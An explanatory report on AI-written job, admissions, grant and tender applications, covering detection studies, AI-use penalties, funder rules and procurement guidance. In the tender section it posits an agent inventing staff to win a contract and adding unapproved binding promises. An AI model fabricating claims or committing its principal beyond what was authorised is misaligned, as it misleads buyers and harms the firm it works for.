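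A fifth of the accountant's 300 applications would be 60 letters to employers who aren't hiring. She can't tell which 60, so she has a reason unrelated to AI to apply more widely. Employers who advertise these ghost jobs burden applicants, just as mass applications burden employers. Ghost jobs also raise the number of applications per hire. If every advertisement attracts 100 applications, and a fifth of the advertisements lead to no hire and the rest to one each, the average is 125 applications per hire.

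### Rejecting real people who seem artificial

In Kitson's report, 89% of employers in Britain and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated. This is a share of employers, so it doesn't show how many applicants were turned away. An employer who suspected one such mistake among thousands of rejections would count towards the 89%. Few employers learn who wrote an application they rejected, so their answers are mostly guesses.

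The question also combines two problems: people who apply under invented or stolen identities, and real applicants who use AI to write their letters. A real accountant whose agent wrote a truthful letter is not a fraud, and a recruiter who rejects her as "fake" is mistaken about who she is. A recruiter who rejects her because AI wrote her letter may be right about the letter and still lose a good candidate.

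Such mistakes are likely if recruiters judge by style, since recruiters in the Dutch study couldn't tell which letters ChatGPT had helped with. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants use AI, and a recruiter who can't detect it rejects 20 people on suspicion. On average, 16 of them will have used AI and four will have written their own letters. Both groups face the same one-in-five risk, so refusing to use an agent doesn't protect an honest applicant. Employers on Freelancer.com may have detected AI use somewhat better than chance.

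Cawley (2026) reports in *Neither side thinks hiring is working* that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. Some of the text they rewrite may be text they wrote themselves.

### The cycle of applications and filtering

Chait calls the combined result an "AI doom loop". Applying gets easier, so people send more applications. Employers then filter more, each application has a worse chance, and people send still more to make up for it. The evidence for these steps varies a lot.

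People plausibly apply for more jobs when applying is easier, but this effect has not been well measured. Simplify's figures and the high rates of AI use are consistent with it, but both come from a period when jobs were hard to find. On Freelancer.com, applications per worker rose only modestly, though monthly limits may have held them down.

Kitson reports that 90% of employers said they had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications. The most common change, made by 49%, was to add another human interview. The World Economic Forum notes that almost 90% of companies were already using some form of AI in recruitment in 2024, so the recent growth in applications can't explain all of the automation of hiring.

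Each application's chance of success has fallen mostly because employers receive more applications per hire. If one hire takes 291 applications instead of 100, the average chance drops from 1% to about 0.34%, however the employer chooses among them. Filtering mainly affects who gets the job, and lowers the average chance further only if employers leave posts unfilled because they can't find anyone they trust. The evidence on that is mixed. Indeed told Walker that filling a job takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic, but Employ saw the time fall from 67.7 to 63.5 days between 2024 and 2025.

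The evidence for the last step, that worse odds lead back to more applications, comes largely from one survey answer. According to HR Dive, 49% of US job seekers in Greenhouse's 2025 survey applied for more jobs just to get past automated filters. HRTechEdge reports what appears to be the same 49% as applying for more jobs than the year before, without giving a reason. HR Dive also reports that 91% of hiring managers had "caught or suspected" deception involving AI, while HRTechEdge reports that 91% of recruiters had detected it. Suspicion is much weaker evidence of deception when recruiters can't reliably recognise AI writing.

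If people respond to worse odds in this way, the effect could be large. Someone who sent 50 applications when one in 100 succeeded would need to send about 146 to have the same prospects when one in 291 succeeds. If everyone did this and the number of jobs stayed the same, the success rate per application would fall again, to about one in 850. Fatigue would no longer stop this cycle if agents did the work, although applicants would eventually run out of suitable jobs.

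The fall in applications at iCIMS suggests that the cycle can slow down. Better information for applicants may also help. LinkedIn told the New York Times that showing premium subscribers how well they matched a job cut their rate of applying for poor matches by 10%.

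## Admissions essays after generative AI

Universities ask for essays to learn things that grades and test scores don't show. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) mentions applicants' writing ability, motivation and fit with the programme. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) explains that medical schools can also treat an essay as a sample of the work to expect from a student.

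An employer hiring an accountant may not mind who wrote her cover letter, as long as it is true, but a university may be testing the writing itself. Universities often require applicants to certify that they wrote their essays themselves. Applicants using the Common Application, a form that many American colleges share, certify that everything they submit is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented" (Thacker, 2026, *Every College Uses the Common App. Most Ignore Its AI Rules*).

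Suppose a student tells an agent about working evenings in her parents' shop, and the agent writes an accurate and moving essay about it. This would be truthful tailoring in a job application, but to submit the essay with an admissions application, she would also have to sign a false statement that it was her own work.

### What essays revealed before AI

Essays carried some information before AI, though it is less clear how. In *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device*, Gandil and Leuven (2022) studied Denmark, where university programmes fill some places by average school grades alone. Most programmes also reserve places for applicants they rank in other ways, using essays, tests, CVs, interviews or grades in particular subjects. Gandil and Leuven compared people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed to estimate how borderline applicants did under each method.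 About 50% of the borderline applicants admitted on average grades finished the programme, compared with about 52% of those admitted the other way.

This advantage came from who applied. Only about 40% of a programme's applicants also entered the second competition, which took more work, and those who did were more likely to finish even when they were admitted on grades. Within that group, the extra material as a whole was no better than grades at identifying successful students.

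Essays may be an exception. In Gandil and Leuven's main analysis of the separate criteria, only essays beat grades at picking students from a fixed pool of applicants. But this advantage disappeared when they allowed criteria to have different effects in combination, and essays instead seemed to attract stronger applicants.

Requiring an essay no longer discourages half-hearted applicants once an agent can write it in a minute. But if readers learned something from the essays themselves, they can keep learning it as long as applicants' own experiences and ideas still come through.

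American evidence is mixed too. Gandil and Leuven cite research by Smith and colleagues in which requiring an essay reduced applications but didn't make first-year students more likely to stay on. But *The topography of thought* found that students whose essays covered more ground later got better grades, even in subjects like engineering and nursing that involve little essay writing.

Essays were also related to applicants' household income. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) analysed nearly 240,000 essays by about 60,000 applicants to the University of California. The essays' topics explained 16% of the variation in household income, compared with 12% for scores on the SAT, the standard admissions test. Richer applicants wrote more about human nature and unanswered questions, while poorer applicants wrote more about managing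 their time and getting help from tutors.

Alvero and colleagues measured what essays reveal about income, not how admissions officers rated them, so their study doesn't show that essays favoured the rich more than the SAT did. A higher SAT score can only help an applicant, but an essay about working in the family shop may both reveal a modest income and impress the reader.

Affluent families are also much more likely to use professional coaching and editing, according to research reviewed in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026). This help can shape the story an applicant tells as well as the sentences. But a coached essay may make admissions readers suspicious if it is much more polished than the rest of the application.

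### Similar ideas in a privileged style

Essays written with AI tend to resemble each other. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) measured how similar each essay was, on average, to others on the same topic. Essays people wrote with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were more alike than essays people wrote alone.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a much newer model. The study compared 1,600 human admissions essays with 1,000 that GPT-5-mini wrote answering the same questions. An essay scored high if what it said was far from the recurring clusters of ideas, or fell between clusters without fitting any. The human essays scored much higher on average.

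To check whether AI simply leaves out bad ideas, the researchers measured how far some 8,700 human essays went beyond the ideas in the AI essays. Applicants who went further had slightly higher SAT scores and college grades, but the link was weak, corresponding to roughly 1% of the variation in SAT scores and a quarter of 1% of the variation in grades. So the ideas that AI misses aren't worse than the others, but they are little help in predicting who will do well.

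A reader could easily overlook how similar AI essays are. Human essays with less common ideas also scored much higher on an automatic measure of creativity, but among AI essays, the score was almost unrelated to how common the ideas were. An admissions officer might therefore find an AI essay original until she had read several more with the same idea.

AI-generated admissions essays tend to resemble those written by privileged male applicants. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* reports this finding from a 2024 study that compared about 25,000 AI essays with more than 150,000 human ones.

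*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers trained programs to predict applicants' backgrounds from their essays and then ran them on AI essays. Depending on the model, the programs attributed 74% to 90% of the AI essays to applicants whose parents had attended college, though only about half of the real applicants had such parents. They attributed 60% to 95% to applicants from private schools, though 85% of the real applicants had gone to public ones. But they usually predicted below-average grades, so AI may make a poorer applicant sound richer without making her sound like a better student.

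### What happened to applicants who used AI

The most detailed admissions data come from Isley and colleagues, who studied 7,462 applications, each with five essays, to a competitive American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. A commercial detector flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants (69% of those from abroad and 39% of those from the United States). The requirement may have discouraged some people from using AI, but most applicants seem to have ignored it.

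AI improved the essays, particularly their grammar, style and clarity, but the programme admitted AI users less often. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After adjusting for about 400 characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimated the penalty at 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays.

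Also adjusting for essay quality raised the estimated penalty for essays that came from AI to 2.6 points per essay, which suggests that better writing had offset about one point of the penalty. Unmeasured differences between applicants could still explain part of this.

The admissions office had no detection software, but its staff could often recognise AI writing. In a test, five officers read up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written. Their accuracy was equivalent to correctly picking the AI essay about 70% of the time when shown one AI and one human essay. The Dutch recruiters judging cover letters did no better than chance. Admissions officers may do better because they read so many essays on the same questions.

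Officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essay's quality and whether AI had written it. This also hurts honest applicants, because people had written about a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written, according to the detector.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They estimated how much each essay's wording resembled AI's. In the 2023–24 cycle, the average was 10% for applicants poor enough to have the application fee waived and 8% for the others. Heavier use was associated with lower odds of admission in both groups. At the threshold for heavy use, poorer applicants' odds were about 22% lower than those of similar applicants who didn't use AI, and richer applicants' odds were about 11% lower.

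The gap is much smaller in percentage points. The university admitted or wait-listed 12.3% of poorer applicants and 26.3% of richer ones in that cycle, so the penalties are about 2.4 points for poorer applicants and 2.2 for richer ones. Poorer applicants still lose a larger share of their chance because it was lower to begin with.

AI may not have caused these differences. The detector could be picking up bland writing that readers would have marked down anyway. Lee and colleagues also found that the gap in admissions between richer and poorer applicants began to shift in 2022, before ChatGPT, probably because many colleges stopped requiring tests during the pandemic.

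Spies and colleagues found that signs of AI use in essays didn't predict who got an interview or a place at an American medical school. They ran a detector on 6,000 essays, half from before ChatGPT and half from 2023–24, when the national application service banned AI writing. The 2023–24 sample included only 93 successful applicants, too few to rule out a penalty as small as the one at the master's programme. The share of personal statements that the detector rated more likely than not to involve AI rose from 2.7% to 12.3%. Essays written for that school looked more AI-written than the general personal statement, which suggests applicants used AI most for tailoring.

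None of the three studies found that AI users had better chances than similar applicants. In the simplest theory, tailoring helps the applicant who does it and harms others. But these findings suggest that even an agent serving only the student from the shop would have a reason not to write her essay. That could change, since the penalty seems to depend on readers recognising AI's style, and the admissions decisions studied were all about essays from 2024 or earlier.

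### Rules about who wrote the essay

The Common Application's fraud policy forbids applicants from presenting as their own "the substantive content or output of an artificial intelligence platform". Brown University and Notre Dame both quote and endorse this rule. Notre Dame warns that it may withdraw an offer or expel a student over content that AI generated, drafted or substantially wrote. The Common Application's policy also covers other people's language and ideas, so an applicant who submits an essay written by a paid coach breaks it too.

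Universities differ on how much AI help they allow. College Transitions' *Will College Admissions Officers Check My Application Essays for AI?* reports that Brown lets applicants use AI to check spelling and grammar but bans it for any other work on the content. According to GradPilot's *AI Attestation in College Applications*, North Carolina State University also allows brainstorming and help with structure, as long as the final words are the applicant's own. Penn Admissions' *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* lets applicants use AI to organise their thoughts or check grammar, but not to generate answers.

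The student could therefore ask an agent to help organize her thoughts about the shop if she were applying to Penn, but probably not to Brown. If she sends the same essay to both, her agent has to follow the stricter rule. She may also struggle to find out what the rule is, since by Thacker's count only 32 of 174 universities mention the Common Application's policy on AI.

Penn suggests that applicants ask themselves whether they could explain in conversation how they arrived at what they wrote. This is a good test for invented experiences and borrowed ideas but a weaker one for authorship, because a student could easily talk about her own life even if an agent wrote the essay. Brown verifies a random selection of applications to deter fraud. These checks can expose an invented club but can't easily establish who wrote a paragraph.

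### Changing what applicants have to do

UCAS, which handles applications to British universities, has replaced its single personal statement with three questions for students starting in 2026. The questions ask why applicants want to study the subject, how their studies have prepared them, and what else they have done to prepare, according to Cherwell's *Students split on latest UCAS changes*. The University of Cumbria's *The new UCAS Personal Statement, explained* says the total limit is still 4,000 characters.

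UCAS's *Personal Statement reform good practice* justifies the set questions on grounds of fairness, arguing that they help applicants who have little experience of writing essays. The questions might also make coaching less valuable, since part of a coach's job is to advise applicants on what to write about. But they do little to limit AI use, because an agent can answer three questions as easily as one.

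The evidence on the new format so far consists of opinions, which can't show whether universities now choose better students. In a survey reported by UCAS (2025), 65% of teachers in England who knew about the change thought it had improved applications, and 8% disagreed. Applicants had shown little demand for the change, as 72% of those in a 2022 survey cited by Cherwell felt positive about the old statement.

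The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Removes Universitywide Essay Question for Fall 2027 Applicants* (2026) reports that Cornell has dropped a 350-word essay it used to require from all applicants, though not necessarily because of AI. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its admissions process in the 2025 cycle after seeing their results, so they left that year's decisions out of their analysis.

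Interviews and supervised writing would show more of what applicants can do without an agent. But in Denmark, Gandil and Leuven found no sign that interviews improved selection. Admission by entrance test, however, was associated with completion rates about 12 points higher than admission on grades, mainly because tests attracted stronger applicants. An agent can't sit a supervised test for an applicant, so this benefit should remain even when applicants use AI. A supervised essay might work in the same way, though the Danish study doesn't include one.

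*The Allocation of Talent Under Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Petersen and Strabo, 2026) offers a more general argument for making applications demanding. In its model, when universities find it harder to judge applicants' skills, they can benefit from getting people to judge for themselves whether to apply, and more demanding applications can encourage this. But a Saturday test is a greater burden on a student who works in a shop that day than on one who doesn't.

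### A cheap coach for poorer applicants?

The best argument for letting AI help with essays is that richer applicants already have help. An agent can ask a student about the experience she's writing about, tell her which part would interest a stranger and correct her grammar, all for almost nothing. Poorer applicants seem to want this help. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI use was 28% higher among them than among richer applicants, which fits the idea that they use AI in place of coaching they can't afford.

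Cheaper help from AI hasn't yet brought poorer applicants equal results. Among applicants whose essays showed signs of AI use, poorer ones wrote slightly shorter essays with a narrower vocabulary. Lee and colleagues also cite research suggesting that richer students are better at getting good work out of AI.

In practice, the rules also restrict AI help more than coaching, which costs more. The Common Application bans essays written by either a coach or AI, but detectors are built to find AI's style and can't recognise a coach's. A university that enforces only the ban on AI therefore takes help away from poorer applicants, while richer ones keep their coaches. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants who would be the first in their families to attend college, asks universities in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* to be open about how they detect AI. This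 wouldn't remove the imbalance, but applicants would know which kinds of help put them at risk.

The opposing argument is that AI will hurt poorer applicants if it makes essays worthless and universities rely more on credentials, much as freelance employers turned to reputation. Whether poorer applicants lose out depends on which credentials replace the essay. Alvero and colleagues' results give little reason to think that test scores reveal more about family income than essays do. Unpaid internships and expensive summer programmes would probably favour the rich much more.

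Even a fair test leaves out some relevant information about an applicant. A student who got a mediocre grade in physics because she was working every evening needs somewhere to say so. In Petersen and Strabo's model, selecting on grades can also turn away people whose strengths are in other areas.

The Danish study suggests that such people may have the most to lose. For borderline applicants who got in through essays, tests and other criteria besides average grades, admission raised the chance of finishing any degree by about 7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for those who got in on grades. Gandil and Leuven didn't separate rich from poor applicants here, and essays were only one of several criteria. But universities that admit on grades alone could reject the people who would benefit most from a place.

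An agent could give the student much of what a coach offers by asking her questions and pointing out where a draft is dull or unclear, while leaving the writing to her. She would have less to fear from a suspicious reader, and the essay would still show how she thinks and writes. Penn's rule seems to allow this kind of help, but Brown's probably doesn't.

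## Grant applications and public tenders

A research funder, like a university, wants to know how an applicant thinks. Nobody has done the research yet, so the funder judges the researcher partly by her plan, including why she chose the question and what she would do if the first experiment failed. Suppose a biologist gives an agent her published papers, the funder's criteria and some successful past proposals, and the agent thinks up a project and writes the proposal. The proposal is then no longer evidence of her judgement, which she will need when the plan stops working, even if every sentence is true and the project is good. A funder that cared only about the idea would have less reason to mind where it came from.

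Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) that a system meant to assess human judgement is now receiving text that only simulates it.

Peer review is also easy to overload. An employer with too many applications can hire another recruiter, but a funder needs experts in the applicant's field, who have their own research to do and often review without pay. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three reviewers write a critique of each application, so a round of 35,000 applications needs 105,000 critiques.

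Reviewers often disagree even when they have time. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) examined 2,267 applications to two British research councils and found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers' scores. At that level, the average scores of two separate groups of three reviewers rating the same proposals would have a correlation of only about 0.49.

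This disagreement matters more when most proposals look good. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of proposals for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships now fall below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. Science|Business reports that some proposals that scored 97 out of 100 in the 2025 round got no money. Better projects or more generous reviewers, as well as AI, could have raised the scores. Whatever the cause, small differences of opinion now decide who gets a fellowship.

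### Six applications a year at the NIH

In July 2025, the NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead investigator. It also said it would not consider applications if AI had substantially developed them or any of their sections. 404 Media quotes the NIH as explaining that some investigators were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly with AI tools. In the announcement, the NIH cited evidence that such tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

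The rules took effect with the 25 September 2025 deadline. According to NIH's official notice (2025), the limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) lets applicants use AI in limited ways to reduce administrative work. Neither document defines "substantially", so the biologist can't be sure how much an agent may rewrite.

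If the NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation, refuse to cover costs, suspend or end the grant, and withhold future ones. Universities also help enforce this. The University of California, San Francisco makes investigators certify that AI didn't substantially develop any section, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. If an agent wrote a section for a biologist there, she would have to sign a false statement, like the student whose agent wrote her essay.

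The limit on applications was unlikely to reduce the workload much, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. If each of them had sent ten, the limit would have removed about five applications for every hundred applicants.

Applications have since reached record numbers. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 round, with some deadlines still to come. The previous record was 33,640, for the May 2026 round. The agency has cut the share of applications that most committees discuss from about half to 30–35%. It first did this to catch up on meetings missed during the 2025 lapse in government funding, and kept the change because of the volume of applications.

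There might have been even more applications without the limit. But a limit per person can't stop the number of applicants from growing, and the NIH's pool of early-career applicants grew by 11% in 2025, according to Smith (2026) in *Funding Forward*. The agency has also proposed capping how many research grants an investigator can hold at once (NIH, *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap*, 2026).

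### Why applications are rising elsewhere

Twelve funders that work with the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) received 17% more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% more in 2025 than in 2022, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. Applications therefore rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025. The increase since 2022 ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

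Rees and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, think AI caused a significant part of the rise, but they accept that nobody can yet pinpoint its effect, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026).

The European Research Council (ERC) shows why the causes are hard to separate. Applications for its Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, rose by 60% to 7,710 in the latest call, and the expected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. But the ERC had also widened eligibility from 2–7 years after a PhD to 0–10 years, as Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) points out. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for Advanced Grants, which support established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. The change in Starting Grant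 eligibility can't explain that rise.

Success rates also depend on how many grants are funded. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, applications rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Together, these changes would cut the success rate by about 72%, and the fall in grants alone would have halved it. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, adds that tighter finances put more pressure on researchers to win grants, so the shortage may also increase applications.

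### What other funders allow

Most of the rules in the table come from Smith's summary of a newsletter by the publisher Elsevier. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the position of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The rule for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, comes from a standard application form that the Dutch government agency RVO explains in its *How to (not) use AI in grant proposal writing*.

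| Funder | Rule for applicants |
|---|---|
| NIH | No applications or sections substantially developed by AI |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | Near-complete ban on applications substantially developed by AI |
| NSF | Investigators answer for accuracy and originality, and NSF encourages disclosure |
| ERC and UKRI | AI allowed for early work such as brainstorming and drafting, with disclosure |
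| Horizon Europe | Applicants answer for everything AI produces and must be open about the tools they use |

An agent therefore needs to know which funder it is writing for. It could draft the biologist's proposal for the ERC if she disclosed the agent's help, but the same draft could make her ineligible at the NIH.

Rees and Wilsdon oppose bans because funders can't enforce them, and Rees says attempts to detect AI produce many false accusations. They want funders to put less weight on the written proposal and more on the researcher's record. But this could hurt people whose field has few resources. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers. A rival who studies English already has data and early results. The lack of earlier research on the smaller language leaves its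 researcher less ready, so if funders keep choosing whoever is readier, that language stays poorly studied.

Funders are also deciding whether AI may help review applications. The NIH bans reviewers from using it for their critiques. ERC (2026) guidance forbids reviewers to upload proposals to outside AI systems or use AI to summarise or assess them. UKRI is first testing AI on past applications, to compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. Its other measures from October 2026 include interviews for higher-risk awards and more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applications.

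The organisers of one UKRI-funded call had already gone further by using AI alone to reject half of the applications from cybersecurity researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After protests, they agreed to reassess every application (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026).

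Yusuf's results suggest that AI could help with a first sort but should not make the final choice. Scores from the best of six freely downloadable models had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. Their correlation with the scores of final panel members was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members. Yusuf suggests using such scores to help find the weakest proposals, a more modest task than eliminating half of them.

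### AI use, success and originality

Funders usually keep unsuccessful proposals confidential, which makes it hard to study who wins. Qian and colleagues obtained about 1,600 NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals, including unsuccessful ones, from two large American universities for 2021 to 2025. They also studied public summaries of 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH awards.

To detect AI, they took summaries from 2021, before AI writing was common, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. This gave them typical word frequencies for human and AI text. They then estimated *α*, the share of AI-modified sentences that best explained the words in later summaries. In simplified form,

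observed frequency = (1 − *α*) × human frequency + *α* × AI frequency.

Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 3% of the sentences in a new batch. Then *α* is 12.5%. The actual method combines many words, since any one word could become fashionable for other reasons.

Qian and colleagues measured originality by how much a summary's content differed from the work the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the summaries from least to most distinctive on a 100-point scale. When an investigator's AI use rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, her funded projects ranked about five points lower at the NSF and four points lower at the NIH. Proposals showed the same pattern.

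The 2021 summaries that GPT-3.5 had rewritten were, on average, about as distinctive as the originals, so the projects themselves, rather than their wording, seem to have been closer to what the agency already funded.

The same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the NIH, with no clear link at the NSF. In the admissions studies, applicants who used AI had no such advantage. NIH projects with more AI use in their summaries also produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though not clearly more highly cited papers. This is weak evidence against the idea that AI merely helped poor projects get past reviewers.

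Because the study compares proposals by the same investigator, lasting differences in talent can't explain the results. But an investigator may use AI for particular kinds of proposals. If she has it write a safe follow-up to her last grant and writes up her riskiest idea herself, the AI-written proposal will look less original and may have a better chance of funding, even if using AI had no effect on either. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations.

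Even if AI did cause the four-point advantage, it might disappear once everyone used AI, like the benefit of the résumé tool, but the loss of originality might remain. A biologist may have a better chance of funding if she proposes something close to last year's winners, but if most biologists do this, the public pays for a narrower range of research.

Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, measured how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appeared in 221,425 summaries of funded grants. After ChatGPT's release, these terms were 52% more frequent at the NSF, 54% at UKRI and 27% at the NIH. By 2026, their frequency had fallen well below its peak at the NSF and UKRI but was still rising at the NIH, which has the strictest rule on AI use of the three.

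This doesn't show that the NIH's rule failed, because many grants awarded by mid-2026 probably came from applications submitted before it took effect. Naser also warns that newer models may overuse different words and that writers may learn to avoid the known ones, so the count can fall even if AI use doesn't. The data include only winners, so they can't show whether AI helped anyone win.

The European Commission's *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026) covers every application by a firm to Horizon Europe. By the end of 2024, about 40% of summaries showed signs of AI use, which was more common among younger and less innovative firms, and in countries where people speak less English. Proposals that relied heavily on AI text got lower scores and less funding, but perhaps only because weaker firms used more AI.

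The study also looked at firms that submitted the same proposal more than once, to separate the two explanations. Adopting AI between attempts didn't appear to lower the score. So AI may help newcomers enter the competition without changing how good their projects look to reviewers.

### How a buyer can choose the wrong supplier

Firms also compete for public contracts through written bids. A council outsourcing its payroll might ask each supplier how it would staff the service and correct mistakes. Evaluators score the answers against published criteria and add points for price.

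Suppose a tender awards up to 60 points for quality and 40 for price, and a firm's price score is 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Two small firms each have enough staff to deserve three out of five for quality, but one firm's agent invents a larger team.

| Tender | Quality | Quality points | Price | Price points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, truthful | 3 out of 5 | 36 | £100,000 | 40 | 76 |
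| Firm, truthful | 3 out of 5 | 36 | £110,000 | 36.4 | 72.4 |
| Firm, inventing staff | 5 out of 5 | 60 | £110,000 | 36.4 | 96.4 |

The firm wins the contract because its bid claims a larger team than it has, and the council pays £10,000 more for a service that is no better. The council may find out only when employees aren't paid on time, and replacing the supplier could take months. But if the firm really had the larger team and its owner had described it badly, an agent that raised the score to five would help the council choose correctly.

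The UK government's procurement policy note *PPN 017* (2025) allows suppliers to use AI in tenders and recommends checking their claims. It treats AI much like a hired bid writer. When a supplier has used AI, the buyer may need to check that the firm can do the work, for example by visiting its site or asking for a presentation. The note applies to central government departments and their agencies, and other public bodies may follow it.

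PPN 017 also suggests asking suppliers whether they used AI and checked the text for accuracy. Buyers shouldn't score the answers to these sample questions, so a firm has little reason to hide its use of AI. If buyers want to score other questions about AI, they have to explain this in the tender documents. Admissions officers in the earlier study gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, but a buyer who followed this guidance couldn't do the same without disclosing it.

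### When more bidders help

PPN 017 describes it as a benefit that AI could let suppliers bid for more contracts. It also tells buyers to plan for more tenders and more questions from suppliers, but doesn't estimate how many. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, describes tender documents as long, technical and demanding to prepare. This work is hardest for small firms without a bid-writing department, so making tenders easier to write could bring in suppliers that now stay away.

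A simple example shows how this could help the council, and when it would stop helping. Suppose each qualified firm's cost of running the payroll is equally likely to be anywhere between £80,000 and £120,000, and evaluating each tender takes £1,000 of staff time. In a standard auction model, the average winning price equals the average cost of the second-cheapest firm, because the winner has to beat that firm.

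| Bidders | Average price | Cost of evaluation | Total cost to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £100,000 | £3,000 | £103,000 |
| 7 | £90,000 | £7,000 | £97,000 |
| 15 | £85,000 | £15,000 | £100,000 |
| 31 | £82,500 | £31,000 | £113,500 |

Going from three bidders to seven saves the council £6,000 overall, but going from 15 to 31 costs it £13,500, because the extra bids barely lower the price and each one still takes time to read. The extra bidders must also be able to do the job, since a firm that underbids because it doesn't understand the work could cost the council more than it saves.

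Research funders can't recover the cost of reading applications this way, because extra applicants don't make research cheaper. An extra applicant may have a better project, but the panel has to find it, and reading applications takes experts away from their own research. An employer offering a fixed salary is in a similar position, though it pays its recruiters for their time.

### Promises that a buyer can enforce

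A tender answer can also become part of the contract. If the payroll firm promises four specialists within a month, the council may be able to enforce that promise. Keeping it costs little for a firm that already employs them and a lot for one that doesn't. So the promise can separate strong suppliers from weak ones even when writing it takes no effort, as long as the council enforces it.

Suppose a firm without the specialists would make £30,000 from the contract by ignoring its promise, but would owe the council £50,000 if the council took action. Bluffing is profitable on average if the chance of the council acting is below 60%. A council that wants to avoid running another competition might not act, and a small firm might be unable to pay the £50,000.

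Job applications contain fewer enforceable promises. An employer can dismiss an accountant for inventing a qualification, but it can't hold her to the enthusiasm she expressed for charity accounts. A research funder can require a researcher to run the promised experiment, but it can't require a discovery, which is what it cares about most.

A tender can bind the firm, so an agent that writes one can seriously harm the firm. If the agent promises an all-night helpline because the buyer seems to want one, the firm may have to staff it or pay for breaking the promise. Someone at the firm needs to approve each commitment before the agent submits the tender. PPN 017's sample question about accuracy gives the firm a chance to do this, but only if a person answers it.

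## What AI developers tell their models, and how the models behave

An agent has to deal with the rules that employers, universities and funders set for applicants, and it also works under rules from the company that trained its model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish theirs at length. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own in September 2026.

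These documents are evidence of what the companies are aiming for. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described.

### The employer as an outsider

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains rules that Anthropic uses in training Claude. It gives Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. If a job-application service ran on Claude, the service would be the operator and the accountant would be the user.

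The accountant therefore shares control of her agent with the service. The service could restrict Claude to accounting jobs without giving a reason, and Claude should normally comply. But the service may not turn Claude against her basic interests, for example by having it slip false claims into her CV to improve the service's success rate.

Claude should take the employer's interests into account even though the employer isn't its principal. Askell and colleagues say that in a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. If Claude were negotiating the accountant's salary, it could keep quiet about the lowest figure she would accept, but it couldn't invent a rival offer. By the same reasoning, her application doesn't have to list her weaknesses. Rival applicants aren't part of the conversation, so they count only as third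 parties whom the agent's work might harm.

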